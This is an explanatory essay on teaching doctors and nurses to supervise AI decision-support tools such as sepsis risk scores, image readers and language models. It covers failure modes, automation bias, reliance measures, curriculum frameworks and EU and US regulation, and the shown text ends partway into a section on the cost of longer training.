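# Training clinicians to supervise AI decision-support tools

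## What a clinician does when supervising an AI tool

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals install these tools expecting a doctor or nurse to notice when the output is wrong. Clinicians supervise a tool by judging each output, accepting or rejecting it, and reporting the tool if it fails repeatedly. Medical educators disagree about whether clinicians need to learn how the tools work to supervise them, and about what to drop from an already full medical course to make room for the lessons.

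### From a red card to a decision

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is easy to mistake at first for something milder. Deaths rise by about 4% with each hour that treatment is delayed, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina therefore built Sepsis Watch, a tool that estimates every hour each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight nurses who worked with the tool in early 2019.

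The model uses the patient's age, earlier illnesses, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs to assess the risk of sepsis. It shows each patient on a tablet as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for someone who already meets the criteria for sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team monitors the cards from another part of the hospital. When a card turns red, the nurse reads the complaint, notes and test results in the patient's record, then telephones the senior emergency physician, who makes the decision. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps the team order and complete the standard tests and treatments, and keeps checking that they are done. If the physician disagrees, the nurse usually doesn't press the point. One nurse told interviewers that arguing made no sense because the physician knew the patient, while the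 nurse was looking at a screen.

Two people supervise Duke's sepsis tool, and the first is a nurse. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that the designers chose this arrangement because they doubted that frontline staff, already tired of automatic alerts, were the right people to receive more. Nurses also sort the alerts first in the programme described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, where they passed about 55% of them on to doctors.

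The Duke clinicians had little information about the model. Its score came without reasons, and when physicians asked why a patient was red, the nurses could not tell them. Nurses and physicians both told Sandhu and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid, so they judged it by its record with their own patients. One physician said that ordering a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) reliably produced a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, although the order itself showed that the physician had already thought of infection. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and had received false alarms about patients whose real problem was chronic lung disease.

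Clinicians can use observations like these to report a faulty tool. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. Several physicians also asked to be told about cases that they had missed and the tool had caught. This feedback matters because an emergency doctor who rejects an alert and sends the patient to an inpatient ward may never find out whether the alert was correct.

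The nurses trusted the tool more than the physicians did. They had also received extensive training in person, while the physicians heard about the programme in meetings and by email. It would be tempting to credit the training, but nurses had helped to design the programme and the team sent them figures on its success, so the interviews cannot separate these causes. (Four of the 15 people interviewed had worked on the programme's development.)

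### Risk scores, image readers and language models

Sepsis Watch is a risk score, which is software that turns a patient's record into a number or a colour. Hospitals have adopted this kind of tool more widely than any other. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year before. The figure includes software for billing and scheduling, but around nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would change. In 2024, about 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

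Image-reading tools work on scans, slides and live video. They mark a suspicious patch on a mammogram, or draw a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, and the clinician looks again at that spot. The best trials of AI assistance have tested these tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

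The newest kind of decision-support tool is the large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose. A doctor or student types in the symptoms and gets a list of possible diagnoses within seconds. Many medical students now do this before they ask a teacher or open a textbook, as Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026) observe in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*.

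It is harder to measure how many doctors use these tools than how many hospitals own them. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January 2026 by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, reports that 72% of physicians use at least one AI application. Its headline figure of 81%, for physicians who use or are aware of AI in their practice, includes 9 percentage points for doctors unsure what their practice offers. Much of the use is for paperwork. Some 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% use it for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12%. Of these uses, only assistive diagnosis is clearly decision support, though summarising the standard of care for a patient's condition comes close. Hospitals are also adding LLMs to their record systems. Becker's Hospital Review's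 *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had integrated generative AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

### How the tools fail

*AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI teaching, points out that judging an image algorithm takes different skills from judging an LLM's summary of a patient, because the tools fail in different ways.

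Dataset shift is a difference between the patients a tool was built on and those it is used on. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic records, sells a sepsis score. One way to grade such a score is to measure how often a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first version gave results from 0.47, no better than a coin toss, to a useful 0.83, depending on the hospital.

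Epic's second version, which the company says is in use at 731 hospitals, does better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found grades between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moves from one to the other can no longer rely on their sense of what a score of 30 means. Not all of this spread is dataset shift, since each system had retuned the model on its own records beforehand. The two systems made up only of large referral hospitals had the lowest grades, probably because their patients are harder to predict.

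A tool can also rely on an irrelevant cue. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, an image reader trained on their photographs can learn to associate rulers with cancer. Duke's physicians suspected that the blood cultures were a similar cue. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons it performed poorly. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert only repeats that suspicion.

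The developers' choice of target can do the same damage on a larger scale. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial algorithm meant to identify the sickest patients for extra care, which used health care spending as a proxy for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients. It predicted cost accurately, and nothing on a clinician's screen would have revealed the problem.

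Missing inputs are easy to overlook. Epic's second sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is back from the laboratory. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour with no blood count available, so the tool could not have warned anyone about them. Clinicians who don't know about this limit may be reassured by the absence of an alert, which in these cases provides no information. LLMs have a similar problem because they receive only what the doctor thought to type.

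An LLM can also invent a drug dose, a guideline or a journal reference and present it as fluently as a correct one. Sánchez reports that experts who graded GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases found 56% sufficient, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so nobody should apply those shares to current models. McGrath and colleagues warn teachers against outdated scepticism and want doubts about LLMs to rest on the models' actual limitations. One such limitation is uneven performance. In an international scientific review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. When an LLM answers a hard question brilliantly, that is therefore weaker evidence that it will answer easy ones correctly than it would be with a human colleague.

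These failures differ in how much work it takes to catch them. An endoscopist can look at a box drawn on a video and judge it in a second or two. Checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Clinicians can't detect some failures by looking at one patient at a time. An outside evaluation of Epic's first model in 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which clinicians at the hundreds of hospitals that had been using it could not have learned from individual alerts.

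Someone has to measure how well AI tools perform, and hospitals do so unevenly. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 58% monitored most or all of them after installation.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, and experiments with planted errors have since found it in doctors at every level of experience. Over-reliance is the observable act of following wrong advice, and it can happen without automation bias. A junior doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis because nothing she knows contradicts it has over-relied without showing bias, and she may have lacked medical knowledge. A doctor who accepts the same diagnosis despite a contradicting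 test result on the screen has shown automation bias. A course that corrects one of these problems may not correct the other.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and it is the natural response to a tool that is usually wrong. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, only 13% to 26% of the hospital visits that the sepsis score flagged involved sepsis, mostly because sepsis is uncommon even in hospitals. Clinicians correctly dismiss most such alerts, but they may get into the habit and dismiss the correct ones too.

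Some evidence suggests that the habit leads to more deaths. In a study at five hospitals, which *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises, patients whose clinicians confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, though, and may have responded fastest to the clearest cases. The habit may also limit how much LLMs help doctors. In a trial of 50 doctors on written patient cases, also in the review by Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could consult it 76%, and doctors without it 74%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or prompted the model badly, but the trial did not measure which.

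Researchers who study reliance therefore use two measures, which a single accuracy figure can't replace. In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses 100 patients, writing down each answer before seeing a tool's advice and giving a final answer. The doctor's first answer and the tool's advice are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the doctor is right in another 10, and only the tool is right in the remaining 20. On their own, the doctor gets 70 right and the tool 80.

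Relative self-reliance is the share of the 10 cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the doctor resists the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 20 cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the doctor adopts the advice. If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the final number of right answers is 60 + 10 × (relative self-reliance) + 20 × (relative AI reliance).

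| Doctor | Relative self-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts everything | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 |
| Weighs each output | 7 of 10 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 82 |
| Never misjudges the tool | 10 of 10 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 90 |

The doctor who distrusts everything resists all the wrong advice but has the worst results in the table. This doctor would rank first in an experiment that showed doctors only wrong advice, and a course that merely made students warier would push them towards the same poor results while appearing to work. The doctor who weighs each output resists seven errors but refuses five good suggestions, a net gain of only two over blind acceptance. As tools improve, there are fewer errors to resist, so a doctor can refuse fewer good suggestions before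 doing worse than blind acceptance.

Both measures require a record of the clinician's answer before they see the AI's, and ordinary practice seldom produces one. At Duke the call might come before the physician had examined the patient or after treatment had begun. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez recommend that students work through a case and commit to a diagnosis before they consult an AI tool. They propose this to protect the students' reasoning, but a teacher could also use the recorded diagnoses to calculate both measures.

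### Where teaching could fit in a medical career

Medical training has three stages almost everywhere, though countries divide the years differently.

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school | 4 years, after a first degree that usually takes 4 | 5 or 6 years from school; often 4 for graduates | 6 years, the last spent working in hospitals |
| Specialist training | Residency of 3 years (family medicine) to 7 (neurosurgery), sometimes a fellowship after it | 2 foundation years, then 3 for general practice or roughly 5 to 8 for hospital specialties | 5 or 6 years for most specialties |
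| Continuing education | Hours that most states and the specialty boards require | Yearly appraisal, with renewal of the licence every 5 years | 250 points every 5 years, at about one point per 45-minute session |

Medical school is the only stage at which all future doctors take the same core curriculum. Students usually start with science in classrooms and move on to placements on wards, called clerkships in the US. Specialist training is mostly paid work under supervision, and a radiologist's training has little in common with a psychiatrist's. Continuing education is counted in hours, and doctors largely choose their own. Nurses qualify sooner, after a three-year degree in the UK or two to four years in the US. They often learn about a particular tool from their employer, as the rapid response nurses at Duke did.

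The stages limit how fast any reform can work. A student who enters a US medical school in 2026 will not finish even the shortest residency before 2033. The median physician in the AMA survey had been in practice for 20 years after specialist training, so no change to medical school will reach that doctor.

There are four competing views on what to do. Supporters of universal teaching want every clinician to have AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how the tools are built and tested, and how they fail, to use and question them. They doubt that people can catch errors in something they do not understand. Opponents of adding AI to the core curriculum answer that it would take hours away from teaching medicine, and that clinicians need medical knowledge to recognize a wrong diagnosis. Advocates of a dedicated AI track, an optional route through medical school or specialist training,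 would teach some trainees in depth and rely on them to choose, test and monitor the tools their colleagues use. Others would rather change the tools and the workplace, arguing that better-designed alerts, monitoring and staffing prevent more errors than any course can.

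## The case for teaching every clinician how the tools work

Supporters of universal teaching trace a tool's errors to its developers' decisions about which patients' records it learns from, what it predicts, which measurements it receives and how high a score triggers an alert. Each decision makes the tool work less well for some patients than for others. A clinician who knows about these decisions can guess which patients those are and check the tool's advice on them more carefully.

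The case for teaching clinicians how AI tools work predates ChatGPT. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (Paranjape, Schinkel and colleagues, 2019) argued that future doctors would have to supervise AI tools and recognise when an algorithm might be less accurate than expected. It recommended teaching the principles behind the tools, because these would stay useful after the tools of 2019 had gone out of date. Its ambitious syllabus put linear algebra and calculus in the entrance exam and added some hardware and software development later. More recent proposals include much less mathematics. *AI in UK Medical Education* (Tan, 2026) treats AI literacy as including ethical understanding and the ability to explain a tool's output to patients and stay accountable for the decision.

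### From the making of a tool to its mistakes

The argument has four steps, and it fails if any one of them does. The clinician has to know something about how developers built the tool. From that, she has to work out which kinds of patient it is likely to get wrong. She has to notice that her patient is one of them. Then she has to look more closely and find evidence against the tool's advice, such as a test result that doesn't fit.

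Knowing how a tool works helps a doctor make better use of limited time. Suppose a tool gives advice on 100 patients and is wrong about 10 of them, and the doctor has time to check 20 thoroughly. If she picks the 20 at random, she will check two of the errors on average. Now suppose six of the 10 errors fall among her 20 oldest patients because the developers had few records of people over 80. If she knows about this gap and checks those 20, she will check six errors in the same amount of time, though she still needs enough medical knowledge to recognize them. If the developers later fill the gap and nobody tells her, she will keep checking her oldest patients even though the errors are no longer concentrated among them.

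Each piece of knowledge leads to a question that a clinician can ask about a particular patient. In the table below, "label" means the outcome that developers trained the tool to predict.

| What the clinician knows | Question at the bedside | Failure that the question can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records the developers used | Does this patient resemble those patients? | Dataset shift, as when a tool built in large referral hospitals misjudges patients at a small one |
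| The label | Is that outcome what I need to know? | A tool that predicts spending passes over sick patients on whom hospitals spent little |
| How common the disease is here | How many of the alerts on this ward are right? | The clinician trusts an alert in a clinic as much as one in intensive care |
| What the score means | Does 30 mean the same here as at my last hospital? | The clinician's sense of a high score comes from a tool with different settings |
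| Which information reached the tool, and when | What do I know that the tool had no data on? | No alert appears because the blood count is not back yet |

None of these questions requires programming, but a medical school can teach only some of the answers. It can teach students that missing inputs make a risk score unreliable. A hospital has to tell its staff, when it installs Epic's second sepsis model, that the model depends on an early blood count, because a medical school can't teach that kind of detail years in advance. With the information they had, the Duke clinicians could have answered very few of the five questions about Sepsis Watch.

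The main reason to teach every clinician, rather than rely on a few experts to find a tool's weaknesses, is that the tool's advice goes to whoever is on shift. An expert can work out that a tool does badly with very old patients, but the doctor on duty has to notice that a patient is 91. Tan adds that optional courses attract students who already lean towards technology. If AI teaching stays optional, the students least likely to question a tool may never learn how to.

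Demand for the teaching is strong. Tan cites UK surveys in which 88% of 484 medical students thought AI was important in health care and 92% of 210 trainees called the AI teaching in their curriculum insufficient. But people can want a course that doesn't help them, so these figures are poor evidence of whether the four steps work.

### The same tool in two places

Prevalence, or how common a disease is among the patients in question, is the easiest of these pieces of knowledge to put into numbers. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly flags 10 of every 100 patients who don't. A hospital uses it on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, and then in a clinic where 2% do.

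| Per 1,000 patients | Ward (20% have the disease) | Clinic (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Patients with the disease among those with no alert | 40 of 760 | 4 of 886 |

The software is the same, but the clinic has far more healthy patients, and one in ten of them sets off a false alert.

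A shorter way to do this calculation is to divide the share of sick patients the tool flags (0.8) by the share of healthy patients it flags (0.1), which gives 8. An alert multiplies the odds of disease by 8. On the ward, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 8 to 4, or a two in three chance of disease. In the clinic, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 8 to 49, or about a one in seven chance.

A doctor who moves from the ward to the clinic without knowing this will follow too many alerts at first. After a few weeks of false ones, she may start to ignore them all, which is also a mistake. In the clinic, a patient's chance of having the disease is 2% before an alert and 14% after one, and the 114 patients who get an alert include 16 of the 20 who have the disease. That is enough to justify a cheap blood test, but she needs more evidence before an operation. The absence of an alert is also less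 reassuring on the ward, where one in 19 patients without an alert has the disease, compared with about one in 220 in the clinic.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they may not be. Patients in a clinic tend to have earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect, so the share of correct alerts there could be lower than 14%.

Many supporters agree with sceptics that this is ordinary medical statistics, which students already learn for blood tests and scans. McGrath and colleagues would teach the difference between fixed rules and probabilistic predictions in existing courses on biostatistics and evidence-based medicine. They want clinicians to be able to interpret sensitivity and specificity, but not necessarily to calculate them. If they are right, teaching this part of AI literacy requires new examples more than a new subject.

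### Two well-known failures

Teachers often illustrate the argument with Epic's first sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It scored 0.63, where chance would give 0.5, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors most need help with patients they have overlooked, but of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

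A clinician who had been taught that the model counted antibiotic orders could have discounted the alerts that arrived just after she ordered antibiotics. But only a team with access to thousands of records could have measured how many cases the model missed.

In the other case, an image reader learned to recognise hospitals. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. The network scored 0.93 on other X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied none of the training images.

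The images contained a shortcut to the diagnosis. Radiographers put small metal markers on patients to tell left from right, and the markers look different in different hospitals. A network could use cues like these to identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Since pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, identifying the hospital gave a good guess at the diagnosis. A model that ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.86, but the shortcut was no use in Indiana.

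A radiologist in Indiana would not have seen these shortcuts in a single X-ray. But if she knew that such shortcuts exist, she could ask where the images with and without pneumonia came from. If they came from different places, the tool may have learned to recognize the place as well as the disease, and she should ask for test results from a hospital that supplied no training images.

Both cases are now out of date. Epic's second sepsis model does much better than its first, and standards for developers have become stricter. Tan describes a 2025 consensus in which 117 experts from 50 countries called for technical robustness, validation and the ability to trace how a system performs throughout its life. Any tool that learns from records can still pick up a cue that stands in for the disease. But a lecturer who presents the figures from 2018 or 2021 as typical of today's tools will teach students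 to reject good advice.

### What experts want taught

Educators who want to turn the argument into a syllabus usually begin by asking experts. Simoni, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this in *What and when*, a Delphi study run between May 2024 and January 2025 to decide what medical students should learn about AI. In a Delphi study, a panel rates proposals over several rounds, and each member sees the group's anonymous ratings before the next round.

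They began with 14 first-year students and two professors at the University of Navarra in Spain, who proposed 134 learning objectives. After merging duplicates, the panel rated 77 of them from 1 (low priority) to 7 (high priority). An objective met the test for agreement if its median rating was at least 6 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than two points. Two rounds of rating, rewording and merging left 35 objectives. The researchers then sent the list to nine medical educators and one AI business expert, who came from the United States, Canada, Chile and Argentina. These ten approved all 35, suggested changes to 15 and proposed four more. After a final merger, 37 objectives remained under seven competencies:

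- define and describe AI
- use AI responsibly to support learning
- critically appraise its strengths, limitations, risks and bias
- explain its role in clinical care, research and quality improvement
- follow good ethical and legal practice
- value teamwork with other disciplines
- stay curious about new AI technologies

The ten outside experts proposed adding critical appraisal, the competency closest to supervision, as a separate heading. They also added an objective on strategies against over-reliance. The researchers then suggested a year for each objective. First-year students would learn how developers train AI systems and how to recognise errors in AI-generated information. Students on the wards would learn to assess the accuracy of AI output, to tell patients when AI has contributed to a decision, and to respond well when a patient brings in an answer from a chatbot.

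The list covers the five bedside questions unevenly. It includes training data and bias, but none of the 37 objectives mentions how common a disease is or what a risk score means, and none requires students to report a tool that keeps failing. A school could adopt the whole framework and still graduate doctors who are surprised by the 14% in the clinic.

Simoni and colleagues agree with most earlier studies on the broad topics, but not on how much the technical basics matter. They cite a Turkish Delphi study in which 75 experts agreed only weakly on teaching how AI systems learn and what their limitations are. A Korean one treated most clinical uses of AI as optional. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and Simoni and colleagues suggest that progress in AI explains the difference. The choice of panel could explain it too. Most of their raters were first-year students who had volunteered for an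 AI project and prepared for it with expert presentations and a journal club, so they were likely to rate AI knowledge highly.

Still, the overall content of Simoni and colleagues' framework is fairly standard. They cite a review that sorted 564 proposed competencies from 54 studies in 22 countries into seven domains, which match the framework's seven. They also say that nobody has evaluated the framework, and that it doesn't show that students who reach its objectives will reason better or keep patients safer, which only trials of trained clinicians can test.

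The AI-PACE framework by McGrath and colleagues focuses more on how a clinician should treat a tool's advice. PACE stands for psychomotor, affective, cognitive and embedded, meaning skills, attitudes, knowledge and teaching that continues throughout a career. The team reviewed 23 papers on US programmes and found that most of the teaching was in image-based specialties such as radiology and ophthalmology. Family doctors and hospital generalists received little, although they will encounter tools from many specialties. McGrath and colleagues would start teaching AI in the first year, comparing it with the physical examination, which 79% of US medical schools begin to teach within two months of students' arrival.

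McGrath and colleagues advise clinicians to assess an AI tool's output as they would a junior colleague's work, watching for the tasks that the tool does badly. The comparison is useful but limited, because an LLM's abilities are more uneven than a junior doctor's. They also observe that when a trainee uses AI, a senior doctor must judge both whether the output deserves trust and whether the trainee has the clinical judgement to tell. AI-PACE, which they designed for a pilot course, is still a plan without results.

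*How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Feigerlova, 2026) describes six prompts, spelling VERIFY, that a teacher can use on a ward round. Students ask whether the AI's answer matches guidelines (validated), contains mistakes (errors), fits the patient (relevant), leaves anything out (incomplete) and shows bias (fair). They then accept, modify or reject it (your decision). Feigerlova also suggests "AI pause points", short breaks in the round when the group questions an AI output.

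The checklist suits LLMs, which give answers in prose that a student can compare with a guideline. It helps less with a sepsis score of 37, which contains no reasoning to compare. Of the six prompts, only the one about bias depends much on knowing how AI systems learn. The other five mainly require medical knowledge, so a tool for teaching AI literacy relies heavily on the kind of knowledge that opponents want to protect.

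### Engineers and clinicians in one classroom

Many of these proposals would have engineers or data scientists share the teaching. That could matter because neither they nor clinicians can easily trace a failure from the data to the patient on their own. In the X-ray case, an engineer can discover that a network responds to the corner of an image, and a radiographer can explain that the corner contains a metal marker. At Duke, physicians noticed that alerts followed blood cultures because they knew what ordering a blood culture implies. Someone who saw only a column of data might have taken the order for a harmless predictor.

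*Artificial intelligence in medical education and the meaning of interaction* (Lang and Repp, 2020) describes an elective seminar at the University of Giessen in Germany that taught 47 students from nine subjects together, including medicine, physics, mathematics, law and history. Researchers at the university taught the 11 two-hour sessions from their own work. Students covered radiology applications, statistics, ethics and the structure of neural networks, and did some guided programming. In a survey at the start, they asked to learn how to assess errors in AI results and how the technical process works.

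On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' rating of their own knowledge rose from 2.3 to 3.8, and their interest rose from 4.3 to 4.8. Only 10 students filled in the final evaluation, which clashed with exams. Those who answered may have been the keenest, and nobody tested whether they could spot a faulty output. The figures suggest that some volunteers enjoyed the seminar and felt they had learned from it. Students particularly praised the discussions between disciplines, and most respondents wanted more time and depth.

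Lang and Repp suspect, based on who attended, that many medical students do not realise how much AI matters to medicine, and that others hold back because they think they lack the basics. They therefore want AI in the regular curriculum as well. But they think larger cohorts should still learn in groups small enough for discussion, which would make their format hard to offer to everyone. A school with 300 students in a year would need many such groups, each with an engineer and a clinician.

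A cheaper option is to bring in engineers or data scientists for part of a course. Feigerlova recommends teaching teams made up of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and educators, and Simoni and colleagues want students to practise working with engineers by the time they reach the wards. Such practice could also help clinicians report problems with the tools. An engineer can act more easily on a doctor's report that the alerts come only after she has ordered a culture than on a complaint that the tool is useless.

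### What the law requires

Supporters also argue that the law already expects clinicians to understand the tools they oversee. This argument has some merit in the European Union, but less than it had a year ago.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools that count as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop or market a system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these articles come close to legally requiring what supporters argue for.

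In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, and the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. The European Commission can also limit some of the duties where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it must specify which ones by August 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission can therefore limit the design duty in Article 14, but not the hospital's duty in Article 26 to choose competent overseers.

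A separate article on AI literacy covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who use AI on their behalf. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The opening explanations in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify the change on the grounds that stringent duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the new duty as closer to an obligation of means than one of result. A hospital has to make an effort, but its staff don't have to pass a test. Mondaq advises organisations to document their training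 but says they need not certify each person's competence.

The duty also falls on hospitals and software companies, and it depends on what staff already know and where they will use the system. A short session about a new sepsis score, with a record of who attended, would fit that wording well. The law does not require medical schools to teach anything, although the 2026 regulation calls AI literacy crucial and says its development should start in education and continue throughout life.

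The US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the independent-review condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, most recently revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the logic of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommends that the software point out a patient's missing or unusual inputs.

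That list covers most of the five bedside questions, so a developer who follows it will give clinicians many of the answers. Supporters can fairly say that such a description is wasted on a doctor who doesn't know what validation is. But the test covers only what the software makes possible. A product can pass it even if no doctor reads the description, and the exemption doesn't require doctors to have been taught about AI.

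### When nobody can trace the answer

An obvious objection to teaching clinicians how the tools work is that in one sense nobody knows. A large neural network turns its input into an answer through millions or billions of small calculations. Engineers can describe how they trained it, but they can't follow those calculations and say why it gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis, so a lecture won't enable second-year medical students to do it either.

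Paranjape and colleagues raised this "black box" problem in 2019. Their example was a system at Mount Sinai that learned from the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted illnesses such as schizophrenia, which psychiatrists find hard to foresee, but there was no way to see which factors it had used. They concluded that the physician needs to understand the inputs and the algorithm to make sure there are no errors. The objection succeeds against that version of the argument, because teaching cannot give clinicians an understanding that the developers lack.

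The version that supporters need is more modest. Knowing where a tool fails does not require tracing how it reached each answer. Zech and colleagues showed that their network did worse in Indiana by testing it there. Anyone who knew the result could be careful with the tool in a new hospital, even with no idea what happened inside it. Doctors already treat many drugs in this way. They prescribed lithium for decades without a full account of how it works, and did so fairly safely because they knew from studies and experience what dose becomes toxic and which patients are at risk. (Some designers would rather have the tool display reasons with each output, which is a proposal about the software more than about teaching.)

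This reply works well for a risk score or an image reader, which does one job and has a measurable error rate in a known group of patients, but it works less well for LLMs. A doctor can ask an LLM about anything, so no single sensitivity figure describes it, and a test on written cardiology cases is little evidence of how well it handles drug doses for children. Companies also replace their models every few months, often before anyone has published a careful study of the old one. Some of what a clinician learns about LLMs will still last, such as the need to supply the full history and look up every reference, but it will seldom help her tell which of two fluent diagnoses is wrong.

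## The case against adding AI to a full curriculum

Even the lasting parts of AI literacy take time to teach, and medical students have little time to spare. Opponents of adding AI to the core curriculum only have to show that the lessons would do less good than whatever a school dropped to make room for them. An hour on telling a heart attack from a panic attack helps a doctor with every patient who has chest pain, and it also helps her notice if her hospital's AI tool confuses the two. An hour on training data helps her only when she is using a tool, and she still needs medical knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

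People can oppose adding AI to a full curriculum and still expect every doctor to use AI daily. One objection to their position is that a school could make room by cutting the least useful hour in its course, which probably isn't worth much. But teachers don't agree on which hour that is. Muhammad Mamdani, who directs the University of Toronto's centre for AI education and research in medicine, hopes that schools will come to teach AI as routinely as statistics. He concedes that everyone complains of having no room. "[AI] is important, and so is everything else," he told University Affairs, a Canadian magazine about higher education.

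### The price of an extra year

A school that refuses to cut anything could make the course longer. In the United States, the added cost to each student starts with tuition. Northwestern University's *Understanding Cost of Professional Schools* gives Association of American Medical Colleges medians for 2025–26 of $43,648 a year in tuition and fees for state residents at public schools and $74,661 at private schools. Living expenses would raise these to $75,654 and $106,787, but students would have living expenses even if they weren't in school.

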